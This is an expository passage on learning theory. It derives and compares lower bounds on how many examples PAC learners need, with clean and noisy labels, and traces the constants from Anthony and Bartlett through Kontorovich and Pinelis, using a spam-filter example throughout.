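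Valiant's 1984 algorithm for monomials starts with every possible condition and deletes those that an example labelled 1 contradicts. Its output always fits the sample. For a finite class of N rules, any learner that outputs a rule in the class consistent with its sample succeeds with (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples, because a rule with error above ε fits m examples with probability at most e^(−εm), and there are at most N such rules. There are 3^n monomials, since each feature can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent, and ln(3^n) is about 1.1n. For n = 1,000 and ε = δ = 0.01, the algorithm needs at most 110,322 examples, and by the theorem every learner needs at least 3,122. The first number is about 35 times the second, and this ratio stays roughly the same as n grows.

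The same reasoning applies to any class in which the logarithm of the number of rules is proportional to the VC-dimension, provided that an efficient algorithm finds a rule that fits the data. One example is k-DNF formulas, which are ORs of any number of monomials with at most k conditions each. The inputs with exactly k ones form a shattered set, because for each of them there is a monomial that accepts it and none of the others. With 1,000 features and k = 2 there are 499,500 such inputs, so any learner needs at least 1.56 million examples at ε = 0.01. Valiant's algorithm for k-DNF is optimal up to a constant, as are the known algorithms for k-CNF formulas (ANDs of ORs) and for symmetric functions, whose output depends only on how many features equal 1.

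For other classes, the theorem exposed a gap between the lower bound and the number of examples that known efficient algorithms use. If a rule is an OR of at most k monomials of any length, with k fixed, the VC-dimension grows only as n. The best efficient algorithm known in 1989 outputs a k-CNF rule and uses a number of examples that grows as n^k/ε. An exhaustive search for a rule of the original form needs far fewer examples but takes too long. Finding such a rule is NP-hard, so probably no fast algorithm exists.

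Half-spaces fall between these cases. Linear programming can find a half-space that fits the sample in reasonable time, but the number of examples that suffices for it exceeds the lower bound by a factor that grows as ln(1/ε). Ehrenfeucht and colleagues asked whether some learner with unlimited computing power could always remove that factor. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) proved that one could.

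## Why does it take about 1/ε² tosses to tell two nearly fair coins apart?

When labels are clean, a learner needs to see a point only once to know its label. But if labels are noisy and, say, 50.5% of the copies of some email are labelled spam, a single labelled copy is almost no evidence of which label is more likely, and the learner has to see thousands of copies to find out. This is why ε is squared in the agnostic lower bound.

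### Learning at a single noisy point

If one rule in H outputs 1 at a point x and another outputs 0, we can put all the probability on x, so that every example is a copy of x and only the labels vary. The label is 1 with probability either (1 + ε)/2 or (1 − ε)/2, and the learner doesn't know which. The labels are then tosses of a single coin, either the heads coin, which favors 1, or the tails coin, which favors 0.

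Suppose it is the heads coin. The better rule outputs 1 at x and errs with probability (1 − ε)/2. The other rule errs with probability (1 + ε)/2, so choosing it costs an excess risk of ε. The same is true, with the rules swapped, for the tails coin. Learning to accuracy ε therefore means identifying the coin. (Strictly, an excess risk of exactly ε still counts as success, but a bias slightly above ε fixes that and hardly changes the numbers.)

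In the spam example with ε = 0.01, suppose every email is blank and either 50.5% or 49.5% of them are spam. The filter has to decide which.

Setting the label bias α equal to ε makes the learner's task hardest. With a larger α, the learner could identify the coin from fewer tosses. With a smaller α, the wrong rule's excess error would be less than ε, so the learner could pick either rule.

Let the lead be the number of heads minus the number of tails. After m tosses of the heads coin, the average lead is mε, but chance typically moves it by about √m. The average lead equals this typical fluctuation when mε = √m, which is when m = 1/ε². With ε = 0.01 and 100 tosses, the average lead is 1 and the typical fluctuation is 10, so the majority points to the wrong coin about 46% of the time. With 10,000 tosses, both are 100, and the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. With a million tosses,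 the average lead is 10,000 and the typical fluctuation is only 1,000, so a wrong majority is practically impossible.

### Anthony and Bartlett's lemma

The intuition shows that majority vote needs about 1/ε² tosses. A lower bound must cover every way of using the tosses. Lemma 5.1 in Anthony and Bartlett (1999), in *General Lower Bounds on Sample Complexity*, a chapter of their book, does this. Someone picks one of the two coins with equal probability and tosses it m times, with m even. Any rule for guessing the coin from the tosses is then wrong with probability greater than

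¼ (1 − √(1 − e^(−mε²/(1 − ε²)))).

If m is odd, m + 1 replaces it in the formula. It follows that a rule whose failure probability is at most δ, for δ below 1/4, needs

m ≥ 2⌊ ((1 − ε²)/(2ε²)) ln(1/(8δ(1 − 2δ))) ⌋

tosses, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

The proof first shows that no rule beats majority vote. A particular sequence of m tosses with k heads is ((1 + ε)/(1 − ε))^(2k − m) times as probable under the heads coin as under the tails coin. This ratio depends only on the number of heads, and it exceeds 1 exactly when more than half the tosses are heads. Any guess for that sequence is wrong under one of the coins, so the chance of error is smallest when the rule guesses the coin that makes the sequence more probable. Majority vote does this for every sequence. As before, letting the rule use random numbers doesn't help.

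Majority vote fails on the tails coin when at least m/2 tosses come up heads. The tails coin is picked with probability 1/2, so the overall failure probability is at least half the probability of that event. Anthony and Bartlett drop the heads coin's contribution, which simplifies the algebra but makes the bound on the failure probability about half as large as it could be.

The next step needs a lower bound on the probability of an unusual majority. The Chernoff bound from the proof for clean labels is an upper bound, so it can't show that large deviations aren't too rare. The normal approximation to the number of heads is close, but it could be too high or too low. *Distribution Inequalities for the Binomial Law* (Slud, 1977) proves that it is not too high in the cases needed here. If a coin lands heads with probability p ≤ 1/2, the chance of at least k heads in m tosses is at least the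 normal approximation whenever k lies between mp and m(1 − p). For the tails coin, m/2 is the midpoint of that range. For example, a coin with p = 0.4 gives at least 50 heads in 100 tosses with probability 2.7%, while the normal approximation is 2.1%.

For the tails coin, m/2 heads is x = ε√m/√(1 − ε²) standard deviations above the mean. By a standard bound, a normal variable is at least x standard deviations above its mean with probability at least ½(1 − √(1 − e^(−x²))). Halving this gives the formula in the lemma, and solving for m gives the minimum number of tosses.

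For ε = δ = 0.01, the logarithm is ln(1/0.0784) ≈ 2.546 and the factor in front of it is 4,999.5. Their product rounds down to 12,728, and the learner needs at least twice that, or 25,456 tosses. With that many tosses, the normal tail is about 5.5%, but the proof uses a lower bound of only 2%, half of which is the 1% failure probability allowed. The proof's minimum number of tosses is therefore quite loose.

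*On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* (Helmbold and Long, 2012) uses Slud's inequality to get a simpler formula, which shows that for ε up to 0.4, the majority of m tosses points to the wrong coin with probability at least ¼e^(−5mε²/4). In the running example this requires 25,752 tosses, almost the same number.

### Measuring the evidence in each toss

Another way to prove this, without the binomial distribution, is to measure how much evidence each toss provides. When ε = 0.01, each head multiplies the odds in favor of the heads coin by 1.01/0.99, or about 1.02, and each tail divides them by the same number. On a logarithmic scale, each toss moves the odds up or down by about 2ε. Most of these moves cancel, because the heads coin produces on average only ε more heads than tails per toss. The average gain is therefore about 2ε × ε = 2ε² per toss.

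This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two coins. The KL divergence from a distribution P to a distribution Q is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. For our coins it is ε ln((1 + ε)/(1 − ε)), which is about 0.00020001 when ε = 0.01. The probabilities of independent tosses multiply, so their logarithms add, and m tosses have m times the divergence of one. With clean labels the divergence would be infinite, because a single label can be possible under one rule and impossible under the other.

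Le Cam's two-point method turns this measure into a lower bound on errors. It requires two distributions that produce similar samples but for which no single output is good enough for both. A learner's output is then in effect a guess about which distribution produced the sample. The overlap of the two distributions is the sum, over all possible samples, of the smaller of each sample's two probabilities. It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if no sample can come from both. Any way of guessing is wrong with probability at least half the overlap under at least one of the distributions. This follows from the same reasoning that showed majority vote is optimal. Whichever distribution the learner guesses for a given sample, it is wrong under the other, which gives that sample at least the smaller probability. The two error probabilities therefore add up to at least the overlap, so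 one of them must be at least half of it.

Scarlett, in *Lower Bounds for Estimation and Learning*, traces the use of the method in statistical estimation to Le Cam's work in 1973. Zhang (2019), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds of PAC sample complexity*, applies it to the single noisy point. There the label is 1 with probability ½ + ε or ½ − ε, so the wrong rule has excess error 2ε, above the limit of ε. But this bias is about twice what is needed to exceed the limit, which cuts the number of tosses required to tell the coins apart to about a quarter. The proof also uses loose approximations, so at ε = δ = 0.01 it shows only that 2,290 tosses are too few.

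The last step is to show that a small KL divergence forces a large overlap. By Pinsker's inequality, the best-known tool for this, the probabilities of any event under the two distributions differ by at most √(KL/2). A successful rule must answer "heads coin" at least 99% of the time for the heads coin and at most 1% of the time for the tails coin. These probabilities differ by at least 0.98, so the total divergence must be at least 1.92, which takes 9,604 tosses. This bound has the right dependence on ε but not on δ. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so Pinsker's inequality never requires a divergence above 2. The lower bound therefore never exceeds 10,000 tosses, even if δ is one in a million.

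Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends the less familiar Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which bounds the difference by √(1 − e^(−KL)) instead. This is always below 1, so the divergence required grows without limit as δ shrinks. *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* derives a convenient version, in which the worst-case probability of a wrong guess is at least ¼e^(−KL). Setting this to at most δ gives

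m ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / (2ε²), approximately,

or 16,094 tosses in the running example.

For coins, the derivation gives a stronger bound if it stops just before introducing the KL divergence. At that point the bound is ¼A², where A is the affinity of the two distributions. To compute the affinity, take the square root of the product of each possible sample's two probabilities, and add up the results. The affinity is √(1 − ε²) for one toss and (√(1 − ε²))^m for m tosses. The probability of a wrong guess is therefore at least ¼(1 − ε²)^m, so at least 32,188 tosses are needed. Replacing the affinity with the KL divergence halves this number. The affinity bound is also stronger than Lemma 5.1, because it counts errors on both coins instead of only one.

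Majority vote limits how much the lower bound can be improved. By Hoeffding's inequality, it fails with probability at most e^(−mε²/2) after m tosses, so 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² tosses are enough to keep the failure probability at most δ.

| Tosses for ε = 0.01 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed, by Pinsker's inequality | 9,604 | 10,000 |
| Needed, by the ¼e^(−KL) bound | 16,094 | 62,145 |
| Needed, by Lemma 5.1 | 25,456 | 117,348 |
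| Needed, by the affinity bound | 32,188 | 124,286 |
| Enough for majority vote, by Hoeffding's inequality | 92,104 | 276,311 |

The true minimum for δ = 0.01 is about 54,000.

Statisticians have studied the choice between two known distributions for over a century, but a general formula for the number of samples needed dates only from 2024. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (Kazemi, Pensia and Jog, 2025) gives a short proof of it based on affinities, with upper and lower bounds that differ by a factor of four. For the two coins at ε = δ = 0.01, the bounds are about 19,560 and 78,240 tosses. The lower bound is weaker than the one in Lemma 5.1, but the formula applies to any pair of distributions.

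### A cost that doesn't depend on d

The coin argument uses only two rules that disagree somewhere, so it applies to every class with at least two rules. Its bound grows as ln(1/δ)/ε² whatever the VC-dimension is. A spam filter with one feature needs at least 25,456 examples, and so does one that chooses between marking everything as spam and marking nothing. The two-point bound for clean labels was at most 459 examples.

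Extra confidence takes far fewer additional tosses than extra accuracy. Reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million multiplies the bound in Lemma 5.1 by about 4.6, whereas reducing ε by the same factor would multiply it by 100 million.

To give a lower bound for learning, the two coins must lean in opposite directions. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) considers a similar problem in which one coin is fair and the other lands heads with probability (1 + ε)/2. The gap between the coins is half as large, so telling them apart takes about four times as many tosses. But this harder problem doesn't give a lower bound for learning, because both rules are wrong half the time on a fair coin, so mistaking it for the biased one doesn't increase the learner's error.

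Failing to identify a coin also matters less when many coins carry evidence about the same label. Helmbold and Long simulated 100 training examples with 1,000 yes/no variables that each agreed with the label 60% or 40% of the time and 99,000 that were unrelated to it. A typical relevant variable would match about 60 or 40 of the 100 labels, but about 5,600 of the unrelated ones would match at least 60 or at most 40 by chance, so no learner could reliably pick out the relevant ones. A majority vote over a large set of variables, most of them unrelated to the label, still classified more than 90% of new examples correctly. The coin bound applies when the learner's whole error depends on one coin, as it does when all the probability is on one point.

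The ln(1/δ)/ε² term also appears in newer learning problems. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (Zhang, 2026) studies learners that must be both accurate and stable. If such a learner trains twice on independent samples with the same random seed, the two resulting rules must agree at any given point except with probability ρ. For classes on finite or countable domains, the number of examples needed grows as (d/ρ² + ln(1/δ))/ε². Stability increases the d term but not the confidence term. The proof of the confidence term again uses a single point with two opposite biases, while the d term needs a separate coin for each shattered point.

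## How does the Anthony and Bartlett theorem reach d/ε² for noisy labels?

A learner needs about 1/ε² examples to deal with one noisy point, whatever the hypothesis class. In 1999, Anthony and Bartlett made this number grow with d by labeling each point of a shattered set with its own biased coin. The learner has to find out which way each coin leans for most of the points, and each example shows one toss of one coin.

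### What the theorem states

Theorem 5.2 in their book concerns the agnostic setting. If H has VC-dimension d, and ε and δ are both below 1/64, every learner needs

m ≥ d/(320ε²)

examples. For the spam filter with ε = δ = 0.01 the formula gives 31,281.25, so no learner can manage with fewer than 31,282 examples. The 1989 theorem for clean labels requires 3,125.

The second part of Theorem 5.2 is the single-coin bound from the previous section, which holds for any class with at least two rules and requires 25,456 examples for the spam filter. The learner has to satisfy both bounds, so the larger one sets the minimum. Here the d/ε² bound is slightly larger, but the coin bound overtakes it once δ falls below about 0.0055. With clean labels, the corresponding crossover came only at a δ of about 10^−14.

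Theorem 5.4 joins the two parts and adds a matching upper bound. There are positive constants c₁ and c₂, the same for every class, such that

c₁(d + ln(1/δ))/ε² ≤ m(ε, δ) ≤ c₂(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²

for all ε below 1/40 and δ below 1/20. The left side follows from the two parts of Theorem 5.2, which combine as the two clean-label bounds did. The right side is a guarantee for ERM that rests on a 1994 theorem by Michel Talagrand.

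If d is finite, the number of examples that the worst distribution requires grows as 1/ε², and a class with infinite d can't be learned at all, as shown earlier. So no class has a rate in between, such as 1/ε³.

The theorem also limits the accuracy a learner can guarantee from a given amount of data. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018) restate it in this form in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*. If m is at least 12.8d, then for every learner there is a distribution on which its excess risk exceeds √(d/(320m)) with probability at least 1/64. With 100,000 examples, this means that for some distribution of emails, the spam filter's error rate is more than 0.56 percentage points above that of the best half-space with probability at least 1/64.

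Without the condition on m, the theorem fails for very small samples. With three examples, for instance, it would require the spam filter to have an excess risk above 100%. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* omits the condition from its statement of the theorem, although its proof uses it.

### A coin on every point

The proof uses a shattered set of d points, each with probability 1/d. Each point also has a hidden direction, plus or minus. The label is 1 with probability (1 + α)/2 at a plus point and (1 − α)/2 at a minus point, where the label bias α is the same for all points. Each of the 2^d patterns of directions gives one distribution that the learner might face.

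Because H shatters the set, it contains a rule that outputs the likelier label at every point. No rule has a lower error, so L* = (1 − α)/2. A rule that picks the less likely label at k of the d points has excess risk αk/d.

The proof sets α = 8ε/(1 − 8δ), a choice explained at the end. In the spam problem, α is 0.08/0.92, or about 0.087. The 1,001 emails of the shattered set are equally common, and each has its likelier label about 54.3% of the time, so even the best half-space is wrong on 45.7% of the mail. The filter meets the target of ε = 0.01 if it picks the less likely label for at most 11.5% of the emails, or 115 of them.

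Setting α = ε, which was best for a single point, would be useless here because the learner would have to be wrong at every point to reach an excess risk of ε, and could never exceed it. A larger α makes each mistake add more to the excess risk, but it also makes each coin's bias easier to detect, since the number of tosses needed grows as 1/α². For α = 0.087, 1/α² is about 132, compared with 10,000 for α = 0.01. Most of the factor of 1/320 in d/(320ε²) comes from this compromise.

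The learner may know the shattered set, the probabilities and the value of α, and only the directions are hidden. On these distributions, ERM amounts to a majority vote among the labels seen at each point.

### From one coin to d coins

Suppose independent fair coin tosses choose the directions. Consider one point, and suppose that the sample contains n copies of it. The labels at other points depend on other directions, so they carry no information about this one. The learner's decision at the point is therefore a guess about one coin from n tosses, and the coin lemma applies. It shows that the guess is wrong with probability at least

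w(n) = ¼ (1 − √(1 − e^(−(n + 1)α²/(1 − α²)))).

Writing n + 1 in place of n covers odd counts.

The number of copies of each email is random. With 31,281 examples, each of the 1,001 emails appears about 31 times on average, and the count typically varies by five or six either way. Anthony and Bartlett handle this variation with Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The function w is convex because 1 − e^(−x) is concave, the square root of a concave function is concave, and w subtracts that square root.

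Uneven counts only hurt the learner. Suppose one email appears 11 times and another 51 times. The lemma's lower bounds on the chance of misjudging them are 17.6% and 10.7%, an average of 14.2%. If both emails appeared 31 times, the bound would be 13.4% for each. So the proof can replace every count with the mean, m/d, and the lower bound stays valid.

Averaged over directions and samples, the learner therefore picks the wrong direction for at least a fraction w(m/d) of the points. As in the earlier proofs, some pattern of directions must be at least as bad for the learner as the average, and the rest of the argument uses that pattern.

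### From the average to a probability of failure

As in the proof for clean labels, the average has to become a probability of exceeding ε. Let Z be the fraction of points that the learner decides wrongly, let u be a lower bound on its average, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1. If P is the probability that Z exceeds γu, then Z is at most 1 in those cases and at most γu in the others. Hence

u ≤ P + γu(1 − P),

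which implies P > (1 − γ)u.

An error fraction above γu means an excess risk above αγu. The learner breaks its guarantee if αγu is at least ε and (1 − γ)u is at least δ. Anthony and Bartlett take u = 1/8 and γ = 1 − 8δ, so (1 − γ)u equals δ. Setting αγu equal to ε then gives the formula α = 8ε/(1 − 8δ). If the spam filter misjudges an average of 12.5% of emails, the probability that it misjudges more than 11.5% is above 1%.

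Like the heavy-point proof, this one depends on a tight upper limit on the error. The excess risk can't exceed α, which is only about 8.7 times ε here. If the proof used a limit of 1 instead, it would give a much smaller lower bound when δ is larger than ε.

### Where 320 comes from

It remains to find how large m can be while w(m/d) is still at least 1/8. That requires the square root in the formula for w to be at most 1/2, so the exponential must be at least 3/4. Taking logarithms gives the condition

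(m/d + 1) α²/(1 − α²) ≤ ln(4/3) ≈ 0.2877.

Substituting the value of α and solving for m/d turns this into

m/d ≤ ((1 − 8δ)²/(64ε²) − 1) ln(4/3) − 1.

Every sample size that satisfies the inequality is too small. To get a simple formula, Anthony and Bartlett look for a constant that works for all ε and δ up to 1/64. The least favourable case is ε = δ = 1/64. There α is 1/7, so 1/α² − 1 is 48, and the right side is 48 × 0.28768 − 1 = 12.809. Multiplying by ε² = 1/4,096 gives 0.003127. Since 1/320 = 0.003125 is slightly less than this, the constant 320 works.

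Away from the corner, the rounding weakens the bound. At ε = δ = 0.01 the inequality allows 36.758 examples per point, so the same proof shows that the spam filter needs at least 36,796 examples rather than 31,282. As ε and δ both approach zero, the constant 320 improves to about 222. At the larger values ε = 1/40 and δ = 1/20, the limits in Theorem 5.4, the inequality allows only 1.3 examples per point, so the proof still works but with a constant of about 1,230.

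Setting u to 1/8 is close to optimal, since no other value improves the constant by more than about 2%. The coin lemma adds much more slack. With 31 tosses of a coin with bias 0.087, majority vote picks the wrong direction about 31% of the time, but the lemma's lower bound is only 13%. A spam filter trained by ERM on 31,281 examples from this distribution would misjudge about 314 of the 1,001 emails, with an excess risk of about 2.7%, nearly three times the target.

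### Assouad's lemma

Zhang proves a bound of the same order without counting how often each point appears. The proof uses a lemma named after the French mathematician Patrice Assouad, which extends Le Cam's two-point method to 2^d distributions, one for every pattern of d signs. Call two patterns neighbours if they differ in a single sign. For any way of guessing the pattern from a sample, the lemma guarantees that under some pattern the average number of wrong signs is at least

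(d/2) × (the smallest overlap between the sample distributions of two neighbours).

To see why, suppose the signs are chosen by fair coin tosses, and consider one position. The sample comes from one of two mixtures, one for each sign at that position, with the other signs random in both. By Le Cam's argument, the guess at that position is wrong with probability at least half the overlap of the mixtures. Each pattern in one mixture has a neighbour in the other that differs only at that position, so the mixtures overlap at least as much as the least similar pair of neighbours. Adding the error probabilities over the d positions gives the expected number of wrong guesses, averaged over all patterns, and for some pattern the expected number is at least that average.

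Zhang applies the lemma to the same d coins, with α = 4ε. Two neighbouring distributions differ only in the labels at one point, and an example lands there with probability 1/d. The KL divergence between two samples of size m is therefore m/d times the divergence for one toss. If m is at most d/(1,600ε²), the divergence between the samples is at most 0.03, and the overlap is larger than 7/8 by Pinsker's inequality. By the lemma, the learner then gets more than 7/16 of the points wrong on average, so its average excess risk is more than 1.75ε. The excess risk is never above 4ε, so it exceeds ε with probability greater than 1/4.

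For the spam filter this requires 6,257 examples, about a fifth of the number from Theorem 5.2. Part of the gap arises because Zhang bounds the divergence by 48mε²/d, although the actual value is close to 32mε²/d. Using the tighter value would raise the requirement to 9,771 examples.

The proof has a weaker constant, but it covers every ε below 1/8 and every δ up to 1/4, and it needs neither Jensen's inequality nor the binomial distribution. It also adapts easily to other settings. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* uses Assouad's lemma to study distributions in which every label has a bias of at least h. Its construction gives an average excess risk of at least (d − 1)/(54mh), provided that h isn't too small for the sample size. With h fixed, the required number of examples grows only as 1/ε.

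A sharper version of the lemma removes the disadvantage in the constant as well. For the d coins, *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation* (2009) gives

average excess risk ≥ (α/2) (1 − √(1 − (1 − α²)^(m/d))).

This has nearly the same form as the coin lemma's bound, α × w(m/d), but with a factor of 1/2 where w has 1/4, because it includes the errors on both coins, as the affinity bound did. Doubling the error fraction allows α to be half as large. The number of tosses grows as 1/α², so this change alone makes the lower bound on sample size four times as high.

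In the spam problem, suppose α = 0.045 and there are 170,000 examples. The average excess risk is then at least 1.035%. Since the excess risk can never exceed 4.5%, it is above 1% with probability greater than 1%. So 170,000 examples, more than five times the number in Theorem 5.2, are too few to keep the excess risk to 1% with 99% probability. Kontorovich and Pinelis improved the bound further by reducing the constant from 320 to 41.3 under the original conditions.

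### Counting bits with noisy labels

*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* shows that the information argument for clean labels also works for noisy ones. The learner still needs a number of bits proportional to d, because it must find the directions of most of the points. But while a clean label reveals one full bit about a point, a label with bias α reveals at most about 0.72α² bits about the direction.

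For the spam filter, let α = 4ε = 0.04. An excess risk of at most ε then means that at most a quarter of the directions are wrong, and the learner needs about 187 bits for that, as in the clean-label calculation. Each example supplies at most 0.001154 bits, so the learner needs at least 161,929 examples. For large d and small δ, the general formula is about d/(61ε²).

This proof is short and gives a much better constant than 320. Independent examples together provide at most the sum of the information each provides alone, so the learner gains nothing extra by studying labels in combination. Quantum examples are harder to handle because each can carry up to log(d/ε) times as much information as a classical one. To show that they also obey a bound of order d/ε², the paper uses a different argument, which treats learning as identifying an unknown quantum state.

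### Earlier versions of the bound

The d/ε² bound is older than the theorem. According to Devroye and Lugosi, lower bounds on the average excess risk that shrink as √(d/m) appeared in Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 book *Theory of Pattern Recognition* and in a 1993 conference paper by Hans Ulrich Simon. Setting such a bound equal to ε and solving for m, the number of examples, gives m proportional to d/ε².

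Simon's *General Bounds on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning Probabilistic Concepts* (journal version 1996) studies concepts that assign each point a probability of the label 1 instead of a fixed label. In one version of the problem, the learner must estimate these probabilities to within γ, except on points with total probability ε. Simon proved a lower bound for this task of order (d(γ) − 1)/(εγ²), where d(γ) is a version of the VC-dimension that counts only points whose probabilities can differ by a margin related to γ. In this kind of proof, the factor 1/ε comes from rare points, and the factor 1/γ² comes from labels that act like flips of coins that are hard to tell apart.

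In 1995 Devroye and Lugosi proved a bound for each fixed value of the best risk L*. They spread some probability over d − 1 points with noisy labels, put the rest on one point whose label has no noise, and compared neighbouring distributions by an Assouad-type argument. For L* not too close to 0 or 1/2 and a large enough sample size m, the average excess risk is at least a constant times √(L*(d − 1)/m).

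Their conversion to ε and δ was much weaker, as they acknowledged. It treats the excess risk as a quantity that could be as large as 1, and the result is

m ≥ (L*(d − 1)/(32e^10)) × min(1/ε², 1/δ²).

With L* = 0.45 and ε = δ = 0.01, this bound requires only seven examples for the spam filter. If δ stays fixed while ε shrinks, the bound stops growing once ε is smaller than δ. Theorem 5.2 avoids both problems because its proof limits the excess risk to α.

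Anthony and Bartlett say their theorem improves the constants in every earlier bound they knew. They trace the method to the 1989 proof by Ehrenfeucht and colleagues for clean labels, and credit Jon Baxter for suggesting the second half of the coin lemma's proof.

The lower bound also holds for partial concept classes, in which a rule may leave some points unlabeled. The d-coin argument requires only a shattered set, and every rule it uses labels every point in that set. The usual upper bound doesn't apply, because ERM can fail for these classes, but Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, showed that another learner achieves the same (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² rate.

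## How close are the known constants to the true minimum?

Theorem 5.2 gives a lower bound of 31,281 examples, but with that many, a spam filter that takes majority votes still has nearly three times the allowed excess risk. The constant 320 therefore comes more from loose steps in the proof than from the difficulty of the task. Kontorovich and Pinelis (*Annals of Statistics*, 2019) removed most of this looseness by solving the d-coin problem exactly.

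### The best strategy for d coins

Suppose the domain has only d points and H contains all 2^d labellings of them. An adversary chooses each point's probability, its label bias α and its likelier label. The learner sees m examples and then labels every point, choosing each label separately, which it can do because H contains every labelling. The learner's excess risk is the sum, over the points where it picks the less likely label, of the point's probability times its bias.

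Kontorovich and Pinelis prove that no learner, randomized or not, has a lower worst-case average excess risk than a simple voting rule. At each point, the rule predicts the majority label among the training examples there. It breaks ties by choosing the first label seen at that point, and it tosses a fair coin if the point never appeared.

The first-label rule protects the learner against an adversary who knows how it breaks ties. Suppose an email appears twice and its likelier label has probability 0.8 (so α = 0.6). Both copies show the less likely label with probability 0.04, and the copies disagree with probability 0.32. A learner that always answers 1 after a tie is wrong with probability 0.04 if the likelier label is 1 and 0.36 if it is 0, so the adversary would choose 0. A learner that breaks ties using the first label it saw is wrong with probability 0.20 in both cases.

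The proof of optimality fixes the probabilities and biases, then chooses the likelier labels by fair coin tosses. As in the coin lemma, no learner then has a lower average excess risk than majority vote. Majority vote treats 0 and 1 alike, so its excess risk is the same for every pattern of likelier labels. Any other learner therefore has at least as high an excess risk on its worst pattern. Earlier proofs also went from an average to a worst case, but they didn't show that a learner could match the bound. Majority vote matches it here, so the bound is exact.

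The exact formula depends on the probability that a majority vote is wrong after n tosses of a coin with bias α. For α = 0.6, this probability is 50% with no tosses, 20% after one or two, and 10.4% after three or four. The second toss doesn't help because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie, in which case the first result stands. Later even-numbered tosses don't help either, for much the same reason.

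These flat steps make the error probability non-convex in n, so Jensen's inequality doesn't apply to it directly. Anthony and Bartlett avoided the problem with a cruder formula that has n + 1 in place of n. Kontorovich and Pinelis show that the exact values at n = 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on form a convex sequence, and they join them with straight lines. Jensen's inequality then gives a lower bound that depends only on m/d, the average number of examples per point.

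### The hardest label bias

When m/d is large, a short calculation gives the size of the worst case. Suppose the d points are equally likely and have the same bias α, so that each appears about m/d times. At each point the likelier label leads by αm/d votes on average, and chance typically moves the lead by √(m/d). Let z = α√(m/d), which is the average lead divided by the typical fluctuation. By the normal approximation, the majority is wrong with probability

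½ (1 − erf(z/√2)),

where erf(z/√2) is the probability that a normal variable lies within z standard deviations of its mean. Each wrong decision costs α, which equals z√(d/m), so

average excess risk ≈ √(d/m) × (z/2)(1 − erf(z/√2)).

The adversary chooses z to maximize the second factor, which peaks at 0.16997 when z ≈ 0.7518. The hardest label bias is therefore about 0.7518/√(m/d). The factor drops to 0.154 at z = 0.5 and 0.159 at z = 1, and to 0.100 at both z = 0.25 and z = 1.5.

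The adversary can't do better in the limit by making some points likelier than others. A point with probability p contributes at most about 0.17√(p/m), and the sum of the square roots of d probabilities is largest when they are equal. So as m/d grows, the smallest worst-case average excess risk that any learner can achieve approaches

0.16997 √(d/m).

For the spam filter, this equals 1% at about 289,000 examples. The hardest bias is then 0.044, so each of the 1,001 emails has its more likely label 52.2% of the time. The voting rule picks the less likely label for about 226 of them.

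The limit, 0.16997, is a good approximation for small samples. With equally likely points, the constant is 0.1676 for five examples on two points and 0.1747 for 50 examples on 20 points. The first value is below the limit, so equally likely points don't give 0.16997 as a lower bound at every sample size. A weaker bound, 0.125√(d/m), holds for any m ≥ 3d/41. It first appeared in *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation*, which omitted the condition m ≥ d/4 that its proof needed and added it in a correction.

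When there is at most one training example for every two shattered points, Kontorovich and Pinelis's bound is largest when the bias is 1, meaning the labels have no noise. The bound is then (d − m)/(2d), the same formula that the simplest shattering argument gives.

On this domain, every version of ERM is a majority vote, and the versions differ only in how they treat ties and unseen points. Their worst-case average excess risk exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times d/m, which shrinks faster than √(d/m). For the spam filter with 289,000 examples, careless handling of ties adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to this risk.

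### Better constants for the 1999 theorem

Kontorovich and Pinelis convert the average excess risk into a probability of failure by capping the excess risk at the label bias α, as Anthony and Bartlett do. If the average is A, the learner fails with probability at least (A − ε)/(α − ε).

Theorem 5.2 can be improved in two ways. If the constant stays at 320, the probability of failure rises from 1/64, about 1.6%, to 23.8%. If the failure probability stays at 1/64, the constant falls from 320 to 41.3, which raises the lower bound on the number of examples almost eightfold. The second result uses z = 0.681 instead of 0.7518, because a smaller bias also lowers the cap on the excess risk. Like the original, both results require m/d ≥ 12.8. Under the weaker condition m/d ≥ 3, the failure probability in the first result becomes 22.7% and the constant in the second becomes 49.6.

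The table lists bounds of the form m ≥ d/(cε²), with the failure probability that each one proves for smaller samples.

| Source | Constant c | Failure probability | Examples for the spam filter (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | 1,600 | 1/4 | 6,257 |
| *Understanding Machine Learning*, corrected | 512 | 1/8 | 19,551 |
| Anthony and Bartlett | 320 | 1/64 | 31,282 |
| Kontorovich and Pinelis | 320 | 0.238 | 31,282 |
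| Kontorovich and Pinelis, for m/d ≥ 3 | 49.6 | 1/64 | 201,815 |
| Kontorovich and Pinelis | 41.3 | 1/64 | 242,373 |

Kontorovich and Pinelis found the mistake that makes the textbook's correction necessary. In the chapter that proves the lower bound, *Understanding Machine Learning* states that m(ε, δ) ≥ 8d/ε² for every δ up to 1/8, which would mean 80 million examples for the spam filter. The proof puts a bias of ρ = 8ε on each shattered point and shows that the average excess risk is at least ρ/4 when m is below d/(8ρ²). Substituting 8ε for ρ gives d/(512ε²), which is 4,096 times smaller than the stated bound. The online copy reaches the correct figure at the end of the proof, but the heading above it still has 8d/ε².

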